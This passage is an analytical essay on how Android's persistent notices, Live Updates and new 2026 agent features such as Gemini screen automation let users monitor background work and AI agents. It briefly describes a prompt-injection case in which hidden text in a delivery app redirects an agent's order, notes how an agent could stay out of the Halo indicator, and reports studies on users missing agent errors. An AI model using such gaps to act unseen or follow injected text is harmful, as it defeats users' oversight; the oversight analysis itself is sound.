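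Android 14 did not satisfy everyone who wanted fewer notices either. In *How to turn off KDE connect's persistent notification on Android*, a user swiped away KDE Connect's status message, but it returned soon afterward, for example when the phone locked. A swipe doesn't stop an app from posting a notice again, and KDE Connect was probably doing so whenever it had something to update.

Once users could swipe the notice away, those irritated by it also had less reason to reconsider the background work itself. Meta explains on a help page that its AI app has to run in the background for some voice controls and for importing media from the company's glasses. On newer phones, users can swipe the notice away and the app keeps running. Meta tells users who can't dismiss it because they have an older version of Android to turn off automatic importing.

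### Google limits what apps can do

While Google was making notices easier to remove, it was restricting the services behind them. When Android 14 made service types compulsory, Google Play began asking developers to justify each type they declared. Google's *Understanding foreground service and full-screen intent requirements* tells developers to describe the feature, explain how a delay or interruption would affect the user, and supply a video of someone starting it. A fitness app's video might show a person starting a workout. A backup app's video has to show someone choosing to back up their files, because an automatic daily backup doesn't qualify.

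Google's *Device and Network Abuse* policy, which is behind these declarations, allows a foreground service only for a feature that benefits users and is relevant to the app's main purpose. Users must have started the service or be able to perceive it, and they must be able to stop it. It may run only as long as the task requires.

The notice matters less under Google's definition of "perceptible" than it did in 2009. Users count as aware of a task if they started it, as in Google's example of tracking a run, or if they get a "clear and accurate notification". Android still requires the tracker to show a notice, but Play's policy treats the runner's tap on Start as enough to show that she knows about the recording. She may have forgotten about it by the time she is driving home.

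From 26 August 2026, Google no longer approves foreground services for geofencing, which detects when a phone enters or leaves an area, and directs developers to a separate tool (Google, 2026). Google's review can stop an unnecessary service before anyone installs the app, but it relies on what developers tell Google and doesn't cover apps installed from outside Google Play.

### Six hours a day

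Android 15 went further and put time limits on two types of foreground service in apps that target it. Data-sync services transfer or back up files, and media-processing services do work such as converting a video to another format. Each type may run for a total of six hours in any 24 while the app is off screen. Android Developers' *Foreground service timeouts* explains what happens at the limit:

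1. Android calls a function in the service, onTimeout(), and stops treating it as a foreground service.
2. The service has a few seconds to shut itself down.
3. If it doesn't, Android raises a fatal error in the app.
4. If the app tries to start another service of the same type, Android refuses, unless the user has opened the app in the meantime or enough of the earlier running time is now more than 24 hours old.

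Android counts the two types separately. An app that has just used one hour for data sync has five hours left for that and all six for media processing.

The limit mainly affects work that nobody has checked on for a while, because opening the app resets the count. Someone who starts every upload by hand gets a new six hours each time and reaches the limit only during a single very long transfer. An app that keeps starting services without its user, under one of the exceptions to Android 12's ban, uses up its six hours and has to stop.

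The six-hour limit differs from Android 13's prompt, which appears after 20 hours and leaves the decision to the user. The limit works even if the user has switched off every notification. But it doesn't cover location services, so a run tracker that the user forgot to stop can keep recording.

### Android 16 closes a way around the limits on jobs

Scheduled jobs, which Google had recommended in 2017 as the alternative to background services, have limits of their own. Android sorts apps into groups according to how recently and how often people use them, and gives each group a quota. Android Developers lists the approximate amounts for regular jobs:

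| App's group | Time allowed for regular jobs |
|---|---|
| Active | 20 minutes in any 60 |
| Working set | 10 minutes in any 4 hours |
| Frequent | 10 minutes in any 12 hours |
| Rare | 10 minutes in any 24 hours |
| Restricted | One session of up to 10 minutes a day |

Before Android 16, an app could run jobs without limit while it was running a foreground service, even if they weren't mentioned in the service's notice. On Android 16, those jobs count against the quota. If an app in the active group runs a foreground service for an hour, its regular jobs can run for about 20 minutes of that hour. The quotas generally don't apply while the phone is charging, and Android's special jobs for file transfers started by the user are exempt.

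CommonsWare's *Random Musings on the Android 16 Developer Preview 2* (2024) called Google's explanation of the change "not well-written" and had to infer from its tone that Android might stop background jobs more often.

Google has continued in this direction with Android 17, which lets an app play sound only if the app is visible or has a foreground service. Google says this is to ensure that the user started the sound intentionally. If an app breaks the rule, nothing plays, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

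### Live Updates

In January 2025 the Android Developers Blog announced Live Updates, a "new class of notifications" for following important ongoing activities. Android 16 came out in June with a notification layout that showed progress toward a destination or a delivery, but Android Authority's *Android 16 QPR1 adds full support for Live Updates* (2025) found that the system still treated these notifications like any others. Google's Pixel phones got the full feature in the first quarterly update to Android 16.

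A Live Update appears at the top of the notification drawer and on the lock screen, always fully expanded. It can also appear on the always-on display, the dim screen some phones show when idle. *Google bringing Live Updates to Wear OS in 2026* (Li, 2025) reports that only the most urgent alerts rank above it. While the user is in another app, a chip in the status bar shows an icon and sometimes a few characters of text, such as "19 km". Tapping the chip opens the full notification.

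Developers have to ask for this treatment. Android Developers' *Create a Live Update notification* gives the conditions:

- The app declares a permission for Live Updates, which doesn't involve a prompt to the user, and requests promotion for the particular notification.
- The notification has a title, and the app has marked it as ongoing.
- It uses one of four standard layouts, including those for calls and progress, and no custom layout.
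- Its channel is not at the lowest importance level.
- It is not the summary of a group of notifications.

The bans on custom layouts and the lowest level rule out two ways developers had made service notices hard to see. However, *Create live update notifications*, on Google's Android Developers site, justifies the layout ban by saying that custom layouts behave differently across phones and Android versions, which makes them hard to test.

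Google also advises developers that the activity in a Live Update should be in progress, have a clear start and end, and need the user's attention throughout. The user should normally have started it. Navigation, phone calls, taxi rides and food deliveries qualify, but advertisements, chat messages and upcoming calendar events don't. A parcel on its way doesn't qualify either, because nobody needs to watch it constantly. A boarding pass can start as an ordinary notification and become a Live Update when the passenger reaches the airport. Music doesn't qualify automatically, because it isn't "time-sensitive" in Google's sense, according to Android Authority.

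Google lists starting a workout as a suitable use of Live Updates, so the run tracker qualifies. Android 16's layouts suited a taxi ride better than a run, but Android Authority (2026) reported that Android 17 would add a layout for fitness apps, timers and travel that could show up to three figures. The runner could then see her distance, time and pace without unlocking the phone.

Users can dismiss a Live Update or demote it to a standard notification. They can also turn off Live Updates for an app, either by pressing and holding one and tapping "Turn off" or through the app's settings. The app's notifications then get no chip or other special treatment until the user turns the feature back on. Google advises developers not to repost a Live Update that someone has dismissed, and warns that unwanted ones may lead people to block all the app's notifications. Users who find a Live Update too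 prominent can keep the information in the drawer, whereas in Android 8 they had to snooze the system notice or, later, switch it off.

### What Live Updates concede about ordinary notices

Google says the chip lets people keep track of an activity "when the notification is not in view". This effectively concedes the old weakness of the service notice, which nobody can read while the drawer is closed. The status bar icon helped only a little, because it can show that something is running but not how far it has got.

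Android Authority's *This new Android feature is amazing, but I'm scared for its future* (2026) describes using the chip on the Paris metro. The writer used to open Google Maps repeatedly to check her journey. With the chip she could watch videos without missing her stop, and she was glad that her directions no longer got "lost among a dozen other notifications". She is one enthusiastic reviewer who was following a journey she cared about, so her experience doesn't show that people would look at a chip for background work that bores them. She also found few apps using the feature. Uber, Lyft and some food delivery apps had adopted it, but Google's own Clock app didn't use it for a running stopwatch.

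### Did Google give up on the notice?

One could read these changes as Google abandoning the service notice as a safeguard. By 2023 users could swipe away nearly any notice while the work continued, and for some kinds of work Google had stopped relying on users to spot a problem. Instead, it reviewed services before release, stopped some of them after six hours and set quotas for jobs running alongside services.

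On a more generous reading, Google was reserving prominence for the activities people want to follow. A phone can't give every background task a place at the top of the screen, and users had made clear they didn't want that. Letting them dismiss dull notices leaves more room for useful ones, such as a taxi's arrival time.

The dates are evidence against a single plan. Google made ongoing notices dismissible in October 2023 and did not announce Live Updates until January 2025, so for more than a year Android had weaker ongoing notices and no prominent new kind. Google also kept more of the old safeguard than the first reading implies. Android still requires a notice, protects ongoing ones from "Clear all" and lists the apps behind them in the active-apps manager.

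A bigger problem for the generous reading is that Live Updates were never designed to expose unwanted work. The app has to request one, and a developer who would prefer that users not know about a service won't do so. For those services the first reading is more accurate, and the change was probably an improvement, because a time limit works even if nobody opens the notification drawer. The second reading fits activities that users start and want to follow, and in 2026 Google chose a Live Update to show what its Gemini agent was doing.

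The forgotten run doesn't fit either reading well. Under Google's policy, the runner counts as aware of the recording because she started it, and the six-hour limits don't apply to location. She might notice a chip showing "19 km" when she next picks up the phone, but only if the tracker's developer has asked for a Live Update and she hasn't turned it off.

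## 2026: how Android tells users that an agent is operating apps

The runner has gone further than she meant to, so she holds down the power button and asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to book her a ride home. Google introduced this feature on 25 February in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026). It began as a beta for selected food, grocery and ride apps on Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and Korea. In November Google was extending it to India, the UK and Japan, according to Business Standard's *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels*.

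### What the runner sees

Google calls the feature screen automation. On its help page, Google describes roughly this sequence:

1. The first time, the runner gives the Google app permission to use screen automation.
2. Gemini may ask for more details and show her a plan, which she can confirm or change.
3. Gemini opens the ride app in a virtual window. She can close the chat and use her phone for something else. A Live Update offers her two buttons, "View progress" and "Stop task".
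4. If she taps "View progress", she sees the ride app as Gemini is using it. She can then tap "Take control" and carry on herself.
5. Gemini may pause and ask her to take over, for instance to sign in, type a password or finalise a payment.
6. She follows the instructions in the chat to complete the last step, such as confirming the ride.

Google's announcement shows a notification for that last step. Gemini has prepared a meal order, and the notification has a button to open the delivery app DoorDash. If the user never completes an order, the items may stay in her cart.

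Google promises in its announcement that Gemini will work in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone", but tells users in a footnote to supervise it closely, which is hard to do while using the phone for something else. On the help page, Google calls monitoring the most important way to protect against risk and holds users responsible for whatever Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

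One of those risks is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in content that it will read. A message inside a delivery app might tell Gemini to send the food to another address. Gemini is supposed to ask the user before it changes an address or writes to a driver, but Google doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will work. A sign that Gemini is busy would not show the user that the address is wrong. To notice the mistake, she would have to open the live view at the right moment, or read a confirmation request carefully when she would rather be reading something else.

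### How Computer Control works

All this relies on Computer Control, the part of Android that lets an assistant see and operate other apps. Google restricts it to assistants that come preloaded on the phone and hold a privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. The developer utzcoz, who published an analysis of the code, found that Android grants this permission only to apps with a digital signature it recognises. So an assistant that the runner downloads from an app store can't get the permission by asking her.

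An assistant with the permission works in sessions:

1. It asks Android for a session and names up to six target apps, which it will operate one after another.
2. Android shows the user a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate those apps.
3. If she agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display, much as it would when casting to a television.
4. The assistant operates the apps there, and can hand control to the user.
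5. The session ends when the assistant closes it, when the assistant's process dies, or when Android decides to end it.

The target apps' developers don't have to change anything. Steps 1 to 4 come from Google's guide. The list of endings comes from utzcoz, who also found that an assistant can't open a session while the phone is locked, so the runner has to unlock her phone before Gemini can begin.

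The dialog is a clear improvement on the permission for foreground services, which Android grants without asking the user. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reports its draft wording from a test version of the system. In that draft, the user reads that the app can "see and interact with other apps' screen content", even in the background. The settings offered "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) and "Don't allow". If the runner picks "Always allow", she presumably won't see the dialog again and will need other signs to know when Gemini is working.

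One of those signs appears if she forgets about Gemini and opens the ride app herself while the agent is using it. In the test version, a warning explained where to view the task's progress, cautioned that stopping might lose it, and offered a button labelled "Stop task & open app". Google had put the warning behind a switch in the code, so it may not have reached every phone. But it's a good design, because it reaches her when she needs the information. Her notification settings should not affect it, since Android shows it as a dialog rather than a notification. utzcoz also found that Android sends the home screen a list of the apps an agent is operating, so that their icons can be marked.

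The published descriptions disagree about how many sessions can run at once. Google allows one at a time, while utzcoz found a maximum of five in the code. The two may describe different versions, or Google may have built in support for more sessions than it currently permits. A single chip in the status bar is enough for one session, but if five were running, the user would need to know which agent was doing what before tapping "Stop task".

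Google's guide to Computer Control does not list a notification among the things an assistant must supply. Android controls the permission dialog, but the guide suggests that Google chose to add the Live Update to Gemini. By contrast, an app can't get the protection of a foreground service without a notice. The guide is only an overview, and Google may use other means to require a notice from phone makers. If it doesn't, another manufacturer's assistant could operate apps in the background and show the user less than Gemini does.

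### Can the user get rid of Gemini's notice?

Users can ordinarily dismiss a Live Update. For Gemini, however, Google's security and privacy post *Android's Agentic Future* promises that users who leave the live view will still see a chip at the top of the screen "that you can't dismiss", so that it is always clear when Gemini is running.

This is the best available answer on swiping, though it is a manufacturer's promise rather than a test result, and it covers only the chip. It doesn't establish whether the runner can swipe the full notification, which contains the "Stop task" button, out of the drawer. Android could block the swipe, as it does for phone calls, or it could remove the notification and leave the chip. On its help page, Google explains how to view, stop and take over a task but doesn't mention swiping.

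If she manages to remove the notification, the task probably continues. Dismissing a notification is not among the events that utzcoz lists as closing a session, although the list includes Android ending a session itself, without specifying when that happens. A user who assumes that swiping the notification away cancels the ride could be wrong, as she would be with the run tracker.

Neither the help page nor the guide to Computer Control covers users who have turned off Live Updates for the Google app or denied it notifications altogether. Under Android's ordinary rules, turning off Live Updates would remove the chip and leave a standard notification in the drawer, and denying notifications would remove both. If Google has applied those rules to Gemini, its promise about the chip doesn't hold for these users. Google may instead have exempted Gemini, or set Android to block tasks that it can't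 notify the user about. Anyone with a supported phone could find out in a few minutes by changing these settings and asking Gemini for a ride.

The answer matters because the runner may have changed these settings long before she used the agent. According to 9to5Google, the Google app is responsible for Gemini, and she could have silenced that app because of an unrelated message. Android's active-apps manager might not list the assistant either, because it leaves out system-level apps and the assistant comes preloaded. She could still check on the task and stop it from the chat if she remembered it was running.

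A newer setting raises a similar question. Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones* reports that users can now hide all notification icons in the status bar. QPR2, the second quarterly update to Android 17, began reaching Pixel phones on 10 November. The setting may well leave Gemini's chip in place, since a chip isn't an icon and Mint doesn't mention chips. A user who chose an empty status bar might be surprised to see the chip, but an exception seems reasonable for a system that can spend her money.

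### The Agents page and the activity log

The QPR2 update also added an "Agents" page to Android's settings. Android Authority found it in a test version on 31 August, under "Security & privacy" and then "Privacy controls" (*Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, 2026). The page is for "agents that can access info or take actions within apps". On the reporter's phone it was empty and prompted the user to install an agent. Mint lists an Agents dashboard among the privacy changes in the finished update, so Google has released the page, at least on Pixel phones.

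Android draws this page itself, so an agent's developer can't style it the way an app styles its notification. There is little reason to hide it, since it appears only when someone opens it in the settings. It is more like the Running Services screen of 2009 than a notice. The runner could use it to check which agents have access to her apps, but it would not alert her when one was booking a ride.

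The page's contents are less clear. Android Authority inferred from the wording that the page would cover other companies' agents as well as those people create with Gemini Spark, a Google service for building agents. The list was empty in the test version, perhaps only because the feature was unfinished. Mint doesn't describe what the released page contains.

In its security post, Google also promised that the Privacy Dashboard, an existing screen that shows which apps have used the camera, location and so on, would "soon" list the AI assistants active in the past 24 hours and the apps they used. Android Authority reported this promise on 12 May, the day Google announced Gemini Intelligence (Brooks, 2026, *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*), its name for a group of AI features on its most advanced phones.

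Google was already testing an early version of the log. 9to5Google's *Here’s everything new in Android 17 QPR1 Beta 2* reported that Google had renamed it from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity". At the end of August, however, Android Authority wrote that the overhauled dashboard was not yet out, and Mint's list for November mentions the Agents page but not the log.

A log would make up for some of what a notice can't do. If the runner missed the chip because her phone was in her pocket, she could check the log that evening and see that Gemini had used her ride app, though the entry would disappear after 24 hours. As Google has described it, the log would show which apps Gemini used but not what it did in them, so an unwanted order and an abandoned search for a pizza could both appear as an assistant using a delivery app.

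### Android Halo

Google's most ambitious plan is Android Halo, a space in the status bar reserved for agents. Google previewed it in May at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. According to Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*, Halo will appear when an agent takes on a task, goes into live mode or sends the user a message. Android Authority likened it to the camera and microphone indicators and described its symbol as a four-pointed star shaped like a compass rose.

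Halo would do more than those indicators. Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, said in an interview that agents would use it to ask questions, report progress and show results. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* that Samat also described a window containing both Gemini and the app it is using, which the user can shrink into the status bar. The agent can't leave that window to use other apps. If Gemini had to ask which of two pick-up points the runner wanted, she could answer from whatever screen she was on.

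Google said that Halo would arrive "later this year", meaning 2026, but it does not seem to have arrived by early December. Mint's account of QPR2 leaves it out, as does GoogleWatchBlog's *Android Update* (2026), which covers the Android 17 features that Google announced at the start of December. Google could still release Halo before the year ends, or to a few phones first.

Until then, nobody outside Google can check how much of Halo the system controls. Samat's descriptions suggest that Android will provide the place for messages and each agent will provide the messages themselves. In a post quoted in FutureFive's *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (2026), he promised an API, a set of functions that other developers' software can call, so that Halo would work with "whatever agent you choose". This would resemble a Live Update more than the green dot for the camera,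 which Android shows because an app is using the camera, whether or not the app's developer wants it to. If Halo appears only when an agent calls the API, an agent could avoid appearing in Halo by not calling it.

Google could avoid this for Computer Control, because Android itself creates the virtual display and can detect when a session is open. It could show the star for the whole session and let the assistant supply only the details. Google's post doesn't make clear whether it will.

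It is also unclear whether users will be able to hide Halo. Samat called it a space where "you can choose to keep tabs on those tasks", which sounds optional. But he was promoting a convenience and may not have been thinking about an off switch. Users may be able to turn off the progress reports and keep the star, which would be better than Android 8's single switch for the whole system notice.

### Agents from other developers

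Users can't simply give another company's agent Gemini's powers. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* reserves Computer Control for the preloaded assistant and describes two other ways for agents to work with apps, both of which depend on the app's developer.

AppFunctions lets a developer offer particular actions that an agent can call directly on the phone. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini for pictures of her cat, and Gemini fetches them from Samsung's Gallery app without opening it. utzcoz found that Android restricts this access to a list of approved agents, and that the user can allow or deny an agent's access to each app. The other way is a remote server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. The agent then communicates with the ride company's computers instead of the app on the phone.

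Neither method needs a virtual window, so the user has no live picture of the app to open. utzcoz classifies AppFunctions calls as invisible to the user, although Android records which agent called which app, when and for how long, and keeps the record for seven days. If an agent communicates with a remote server instead, Android may have nothing to record. Gemini can also use either a direct connection to an app or screen automation, and Google has it use the direct connection where one exists. The runner might therefore not see the Live Update described above when she gets a ride, depending on how her ride app connects to Gemini.

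An outside developer might still want an agent that operates apps through their screens. A foreground service would keep such an agent from being killed, but it confers no power to see or tap other apps, so the developer would need some other means of doing that. The service's notice would follow the ordinary rules, whatever the agent was doing:

| | Gemini, using Computer Control | Another developer's agent, using a foreground service |
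|---|---|---|
| Who writes the notice | Google | The agent's developer |
| Swiping it away | Google says the chip stays | The notice goes and the agent keeps working |
| If the user denies notifications | Google's help page doesn't cover this | The notice doesn't appear in the drawer |
| What Android knows about the work | Which apps the agent is operating | The service's declared type |
| Stopping from outside the agent's app | "Stop task" in the Live Update | Stop in the active-apps manager, which ends the whole app |

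Meta's AI app is a milder example of the right-hand column. It keeps running after users swipe its notice away, but its background work doesn't involve operating other apps. If Meta or anyone else ran a phone agent in the same way, users could swipe its notice away just as easily while the agent was ordering their dinner.

A careful developer could do better within the rules. Booking a ride has a clear start and end, so the developer could ask for a Live Update that names the ride app and has a button to stop the task cleanly. A less careful developer could post only a notice reading "Assistant is active". The active-apps manager would then show the runner the agent's name and a Stop button, but not which of her apps the agent was using.

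## Where the comparison between background services and agents holds and where it fails

Asking Gemini for a ride is much like starting a run tracker. In both cases, the user starts a job with a definite end, puts the phone away and expects to find out how it went. How users have treated Android's service notices should therefore be a good guide to whether they will keep, ignore or swipe away an agent's notice. It is a poorer guide to whether the notice will protect them, because a tracker that runs too long wastes battery and records more than the user wanted, while an agent can spend the user's money in three minutes.

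### Requested tasks and standing orders

Booking a ride is similar to playing music or recording a run, the kind of work for which CommonsWare thought users would accept a notice. Jin and colleagues also use background music as an example of a task for an agent. In their desktop prototype, Orvlet, a user asks for quiet music and goes back to writing. The music may play for hours, but the user attends to it for only a few seconds at a time. A small label at the edge of the screen keeps the main control within reach and turns semi-transparent after three seconds.

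A notice is even more justified for the ride than for the music. The booking is over in minutes, its status changes, and the runner is waiting for the result, so she has little reason to remove a notice that tells her whether a car is coming.

Suppose she asks an agent to watch a website for a place in a popular race and buy one if the price falls below £60. The notice might stay on her phone for weeks without showing anything new. This is much closer to the case of a VPN or KDE Connect, whose users knew what was running and wanted the notice gone. An agent that reorders her groceries every Sunday falls in between. She set it up herself, but perhaps months ago, and she could have forgotten it as she forgot the tracker on the drive home.

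There is a good argument against treating the race agent like a VPN, even though their notices are equally boring. A VPN does the same thing all day, so someone who hides its notice loses very little information. The race agent does nothing of interest for three weeks and then spends £60. If the runner had hidden its notice out of boredom, she would miss the one time it changed. Her bank might tell her about the payment, but only afterwards.

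The number of competing notices depends on the same distinction. Google's guide to Computer Control allows one agent session at a time, so the ride's notice competes with the runner's ordinary notifications but not with notices from other agents. Notices for standing orders could pile up the way permanent service notices did. Jin and colleagues describe the problem that several agents may each have a reasonable question and ask at the same moment, but they don't claim to have solved it. Grouping the questions reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent question, and giving one agent prominence makes the others easy to overlook.

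### When the notice itself is wrong

Google writes Gemini's notice and wants people to see it, so the evasion of 2012 is unlikely to recur with Gemini, though it could with other companies' agents. Service notices were meant to discourage unnecessary work, but Gemini's notice would not discourage much of it, because the agent's work is the feature Google wants people to use.

A more likely problem is that the notice will be unintentionally wrong. The 19 km in the tracker's notice comes from location readings, but a notice that reads "Booking a ride to Park Road" comes from an agent that may have misunderstood where the runner wants to go. If it has, the notice will show the wrong address with no sign of an error.

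*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that tries to deal with this. It turns the user's request into a list of things that should change and things that must not. For example, if an agent is moving a meeting, the user can specify that a flight she has already booked must stay the same. A separate checker then compares fresh images of the apps with the list before the system marks the task as complete. A notice backed by such a checker could warn the runner that something was wrong. Without the checker, the notice can only show the agent's own account, and she has to catch the error herself.

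### What a late stop can still prevent

If the runner notices the forgotten tracker after an hour, she has lost an hour's battery and privacy. The loss grows the longer she takes, but stopping the tracker late nearly always prevents some further loss. An agent's purchase does all its harm at once, so she can prevent the loss only by stopping the agent before it pays.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. A spying app may already have uploaded a recording before its victim finds the service, and stopping the service won't undo the upload. Many agent tasks, meanwhile, can't do much damage. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing with an agent that operated websites. About 58% of the tasks people chose were searches for information, and under 5% were in the category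 that included buying things. But the agent was a research tool, and people may have been less willing to trust it with money than they would a finished product.

Yang and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones, which helps show what a Stop button can do. If Gemini has put the wrong item in a cart, the user can take it out. If it has booked the wrong ride, she can cancel and perhaps pay a fee, which makes up for the mistake without erasing it. She can't unsend a message that the driver has already read. Tapping "Stop task" prevents the next action but leaves the earlier ones in place, so she still has to find out what the agent did. Even Yang and colleagues' prototype can't simply return other companies' apps to an earlier state, so it offers only the remedies those apps support.

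Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause problems. If the runner asked Gemini to replace one ride with another, she might stop it after it had cancelled the first and before it had booked the second, which could leave her without a way home. Stopping the tracker suddenly can lose the record of her run, but that is less serious.

### A three-minute example

A simple calculation shows how much the short time matters. Suppose an agent places a wrong order that can't be undone three minutes after it starts, and the notice shows the mistake from the start. The user looks at her phone at random, once every ten minutes on average. She reads the notice half the times she looks, and half of the people who read it spot the error and stop the agent. All these numbers are assumptions.

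The chance of at least one look in the first three minutes is 1 − e^(−3/10), or about 26%. For 1,000 mistaken orders, the results are:

| What has to happen | Assumption | Orders remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The user looks within three minutes | One look every ten minutes, on average | 259 |
| She takes in the notice | Half of looks | 130 |
| She spots the error and stops the agent | Half of readers | 65 |

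The notice stops about 6.5% of the errors. If the agent took several hours to reach the purchase, the user would almost certainly look in time, and the notice would stop about 25%.

The 25% figure also assumes that someone who misses the notice or the error at her first look will keep missing it. If every look instead gave her a fresh chance, she would stop about 7% of errors within three minutes, 78% within an hour and 99% within three hours. People probably fall between these two cases, since few participants in Guerra and colleagues' first indicator experiment corrected themselves on a second look. Under either assumption, the same notice works far better for a service that runs all afternoon than for an agent that finishes in three minutes.

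A warning based on running time would not fill the gap. If each task takes four minutes (again an assumption), an agent would have to run 300 tasks a day to reach the 20 hours that trigger Android's prompt. Google also limits how many screen automation requests a user can make each day.

Three minutes may be an overestimate. In the study by Huq and colleagues, assigned tasks took just under two minutes on average, and participants' own tasks took about a minute and a half. If the agent placed its order after 90 seconds, the notice would stop about 3.5% of errors. But these agents worked in a web browser, and an agent that operates phone apps could be slower.

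### How often people check on an agent

There seem to be no published figures on how often people look at a phone agent while it works. The closest evidence comes from people using computers, many of them programmers, and it varies widely with the setting.

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people do sums while an agent filled in a spreadsheet behind the window they were working in. The researchers had the agent enter two wrong scores in each column. In eight-minute sessions, participants switched to the agent's task about 12 or 13 times, or once every 40 seconds or so. At that rate, the user in the example would almost certainly look before minute three, and the notice would stop nearly 25% of errors instead of 6.5%.

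But Chang and colleagues had given participants a strong reason to check. They deducted 12 points for a wrong entry and awarded three for a correct one, and they chose that penalty because people in pilot tests overlooked errors when it was smaller. Participants also knew the agent was unreliable, because they learned their scores after every session. The runner, by contrast, may have had ten good rides in a row from Gemini, which would give her little reason to expect a mistake, and she can't see the screen while her phone is in her pocket.

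People report watching agents much less steadily than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 people who work in software about the agents they use. About 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52% check the result at the end, and 40% let it run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many probably do all three at different times. About 70% said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky, and 32% pay less once an agent has proved reliable. Respondents may have described themselves as more careful than they are.

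Data from actual use supports this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic on Claude Code, its agent for programmers. New users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Experienced users apparently stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Google expects people to supervise Gemini in roughly this way, but a programmer usually has the agent's output on a large screen and knows what a mistake looks like.

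Participants in Huq and colleagues' study also intervened fairly often, taking an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in each assigned task and 0.9 of the 7 steps in each task of their own. The paper's overall totals imply a larger human share, about a third. The researchers sorted participants into four groups, one of which hardly intervened. Everyone had agreed to work alongside the agent, so the study is weak evidence of how often people check on an agent they have left alone.

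The study helps explain what users would look for when checking on an agent. Participants corrected its mistakes and helped it with awkward web pages, but they also intervened over preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some realised they cared which brand of toothpaste the agent bought only when they saw it choosing one. A notice reading "Adding toothpaste to cart" would be accurate but wouldn't have helped them, because it doesn't name the brand.

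These studies support the assumption that people look in now and then, and more often when a mistake would be serious, but none supports the ten-minute figure. Some people also rely on other methods. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. A notice mainly helps people watch the agent work.

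### Whether they read it and spot the error

The assumption that people take in the notice half the times they look may be too generous for someone who is busy. Chang and colleagues tested a small window that, like a persistent notice, stayed in view and summarised the agent's progress in text. Participants using it left an average of 2.32 errors in the spreadsheet, compared with 2.51 for those with only the agent's chat window, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant found it impossible to read the text and do the sums at the same time. Another felt that because the window never changed colour, it "made it seem everything was fine".

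Participants left only 1.31 errors with the researchers' full design, Sidekick, though they spent no more time checking. Its window was green when work was going well and turned yellow, orange and then red as the agent's errors accumulated. Sidekick paused the agent when the window turned red. Most participants credited the colours, but the design also showed small pictures of the agent's screen and replayed its recent steps when people returned, so the study can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the other features. The window turned yellow only after more than three errors in a row, so two wrong scores in a column might not have changed its colour.

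The last assumption, that half of readers spot the error, looks about right for an obvious mistake and too high for a subtle one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the fault was hidden and the code passed the automatic checks, participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They could read and test the code, and they knew that the checks didn't cover everything. Among those who missed the fault, 79% of the ratings showed high confidence that the work met the requirements. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

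A wrong address is easier to recognise than a fault in a program, so the runner might do better than 39% if she read the notice carefully. But she has only seconds to glance at it while stopped at a traffic light, rather than ten minutes, and she may feel just as sure afterwards that everything is in order.

Participants readily dealt with faults that made the checks fail, and doing so seems to have made them briefly more careful. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others. If the pattern holds for phone agents, the runner will be least alert after several successful rides in a row.

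Supervision can work when people give it their full attention. On 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people fell for fewer manipulative designs, such as pages that steer customers towards a choice they didn't intend, when they supervised an agent than when they did the task themselves. This was partly because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page, and eight participants described switching between the agent's plan and its actions, often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly. A notice in a closed drawer has little chance of alerting people to an action they can miss even while watching the screen.

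### Pausing to ask

Unlike a notice, a pause for confirmation doesn't rely on the user happening to look. If the agent in the example stops at minute three and can't order anything until the user agrees, she has to see the request before the agent spends any money. We still assume that half of readers spot the error. The pause would then stop 50% of errors if she always read the request and 25% if she read it half the time, compared with 6.5% for the notice.

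A silent request delays the booking. Because the user checks her phone at random times, she takes another ten minutes on average to find the request, so a three-minute booking takes 13 minutes. A sound would shorten the wait by interrupting her.

People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's programming agent. The researchers replaced one permission request per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

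In the example, a catch rate of 13.6% would still be about twice the notice's, but 5% would be slightly worse. Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than the runner does. The basic finding that people stop reading a message that is nearly always harmless is still believable, and it resembles what happened with service notices.

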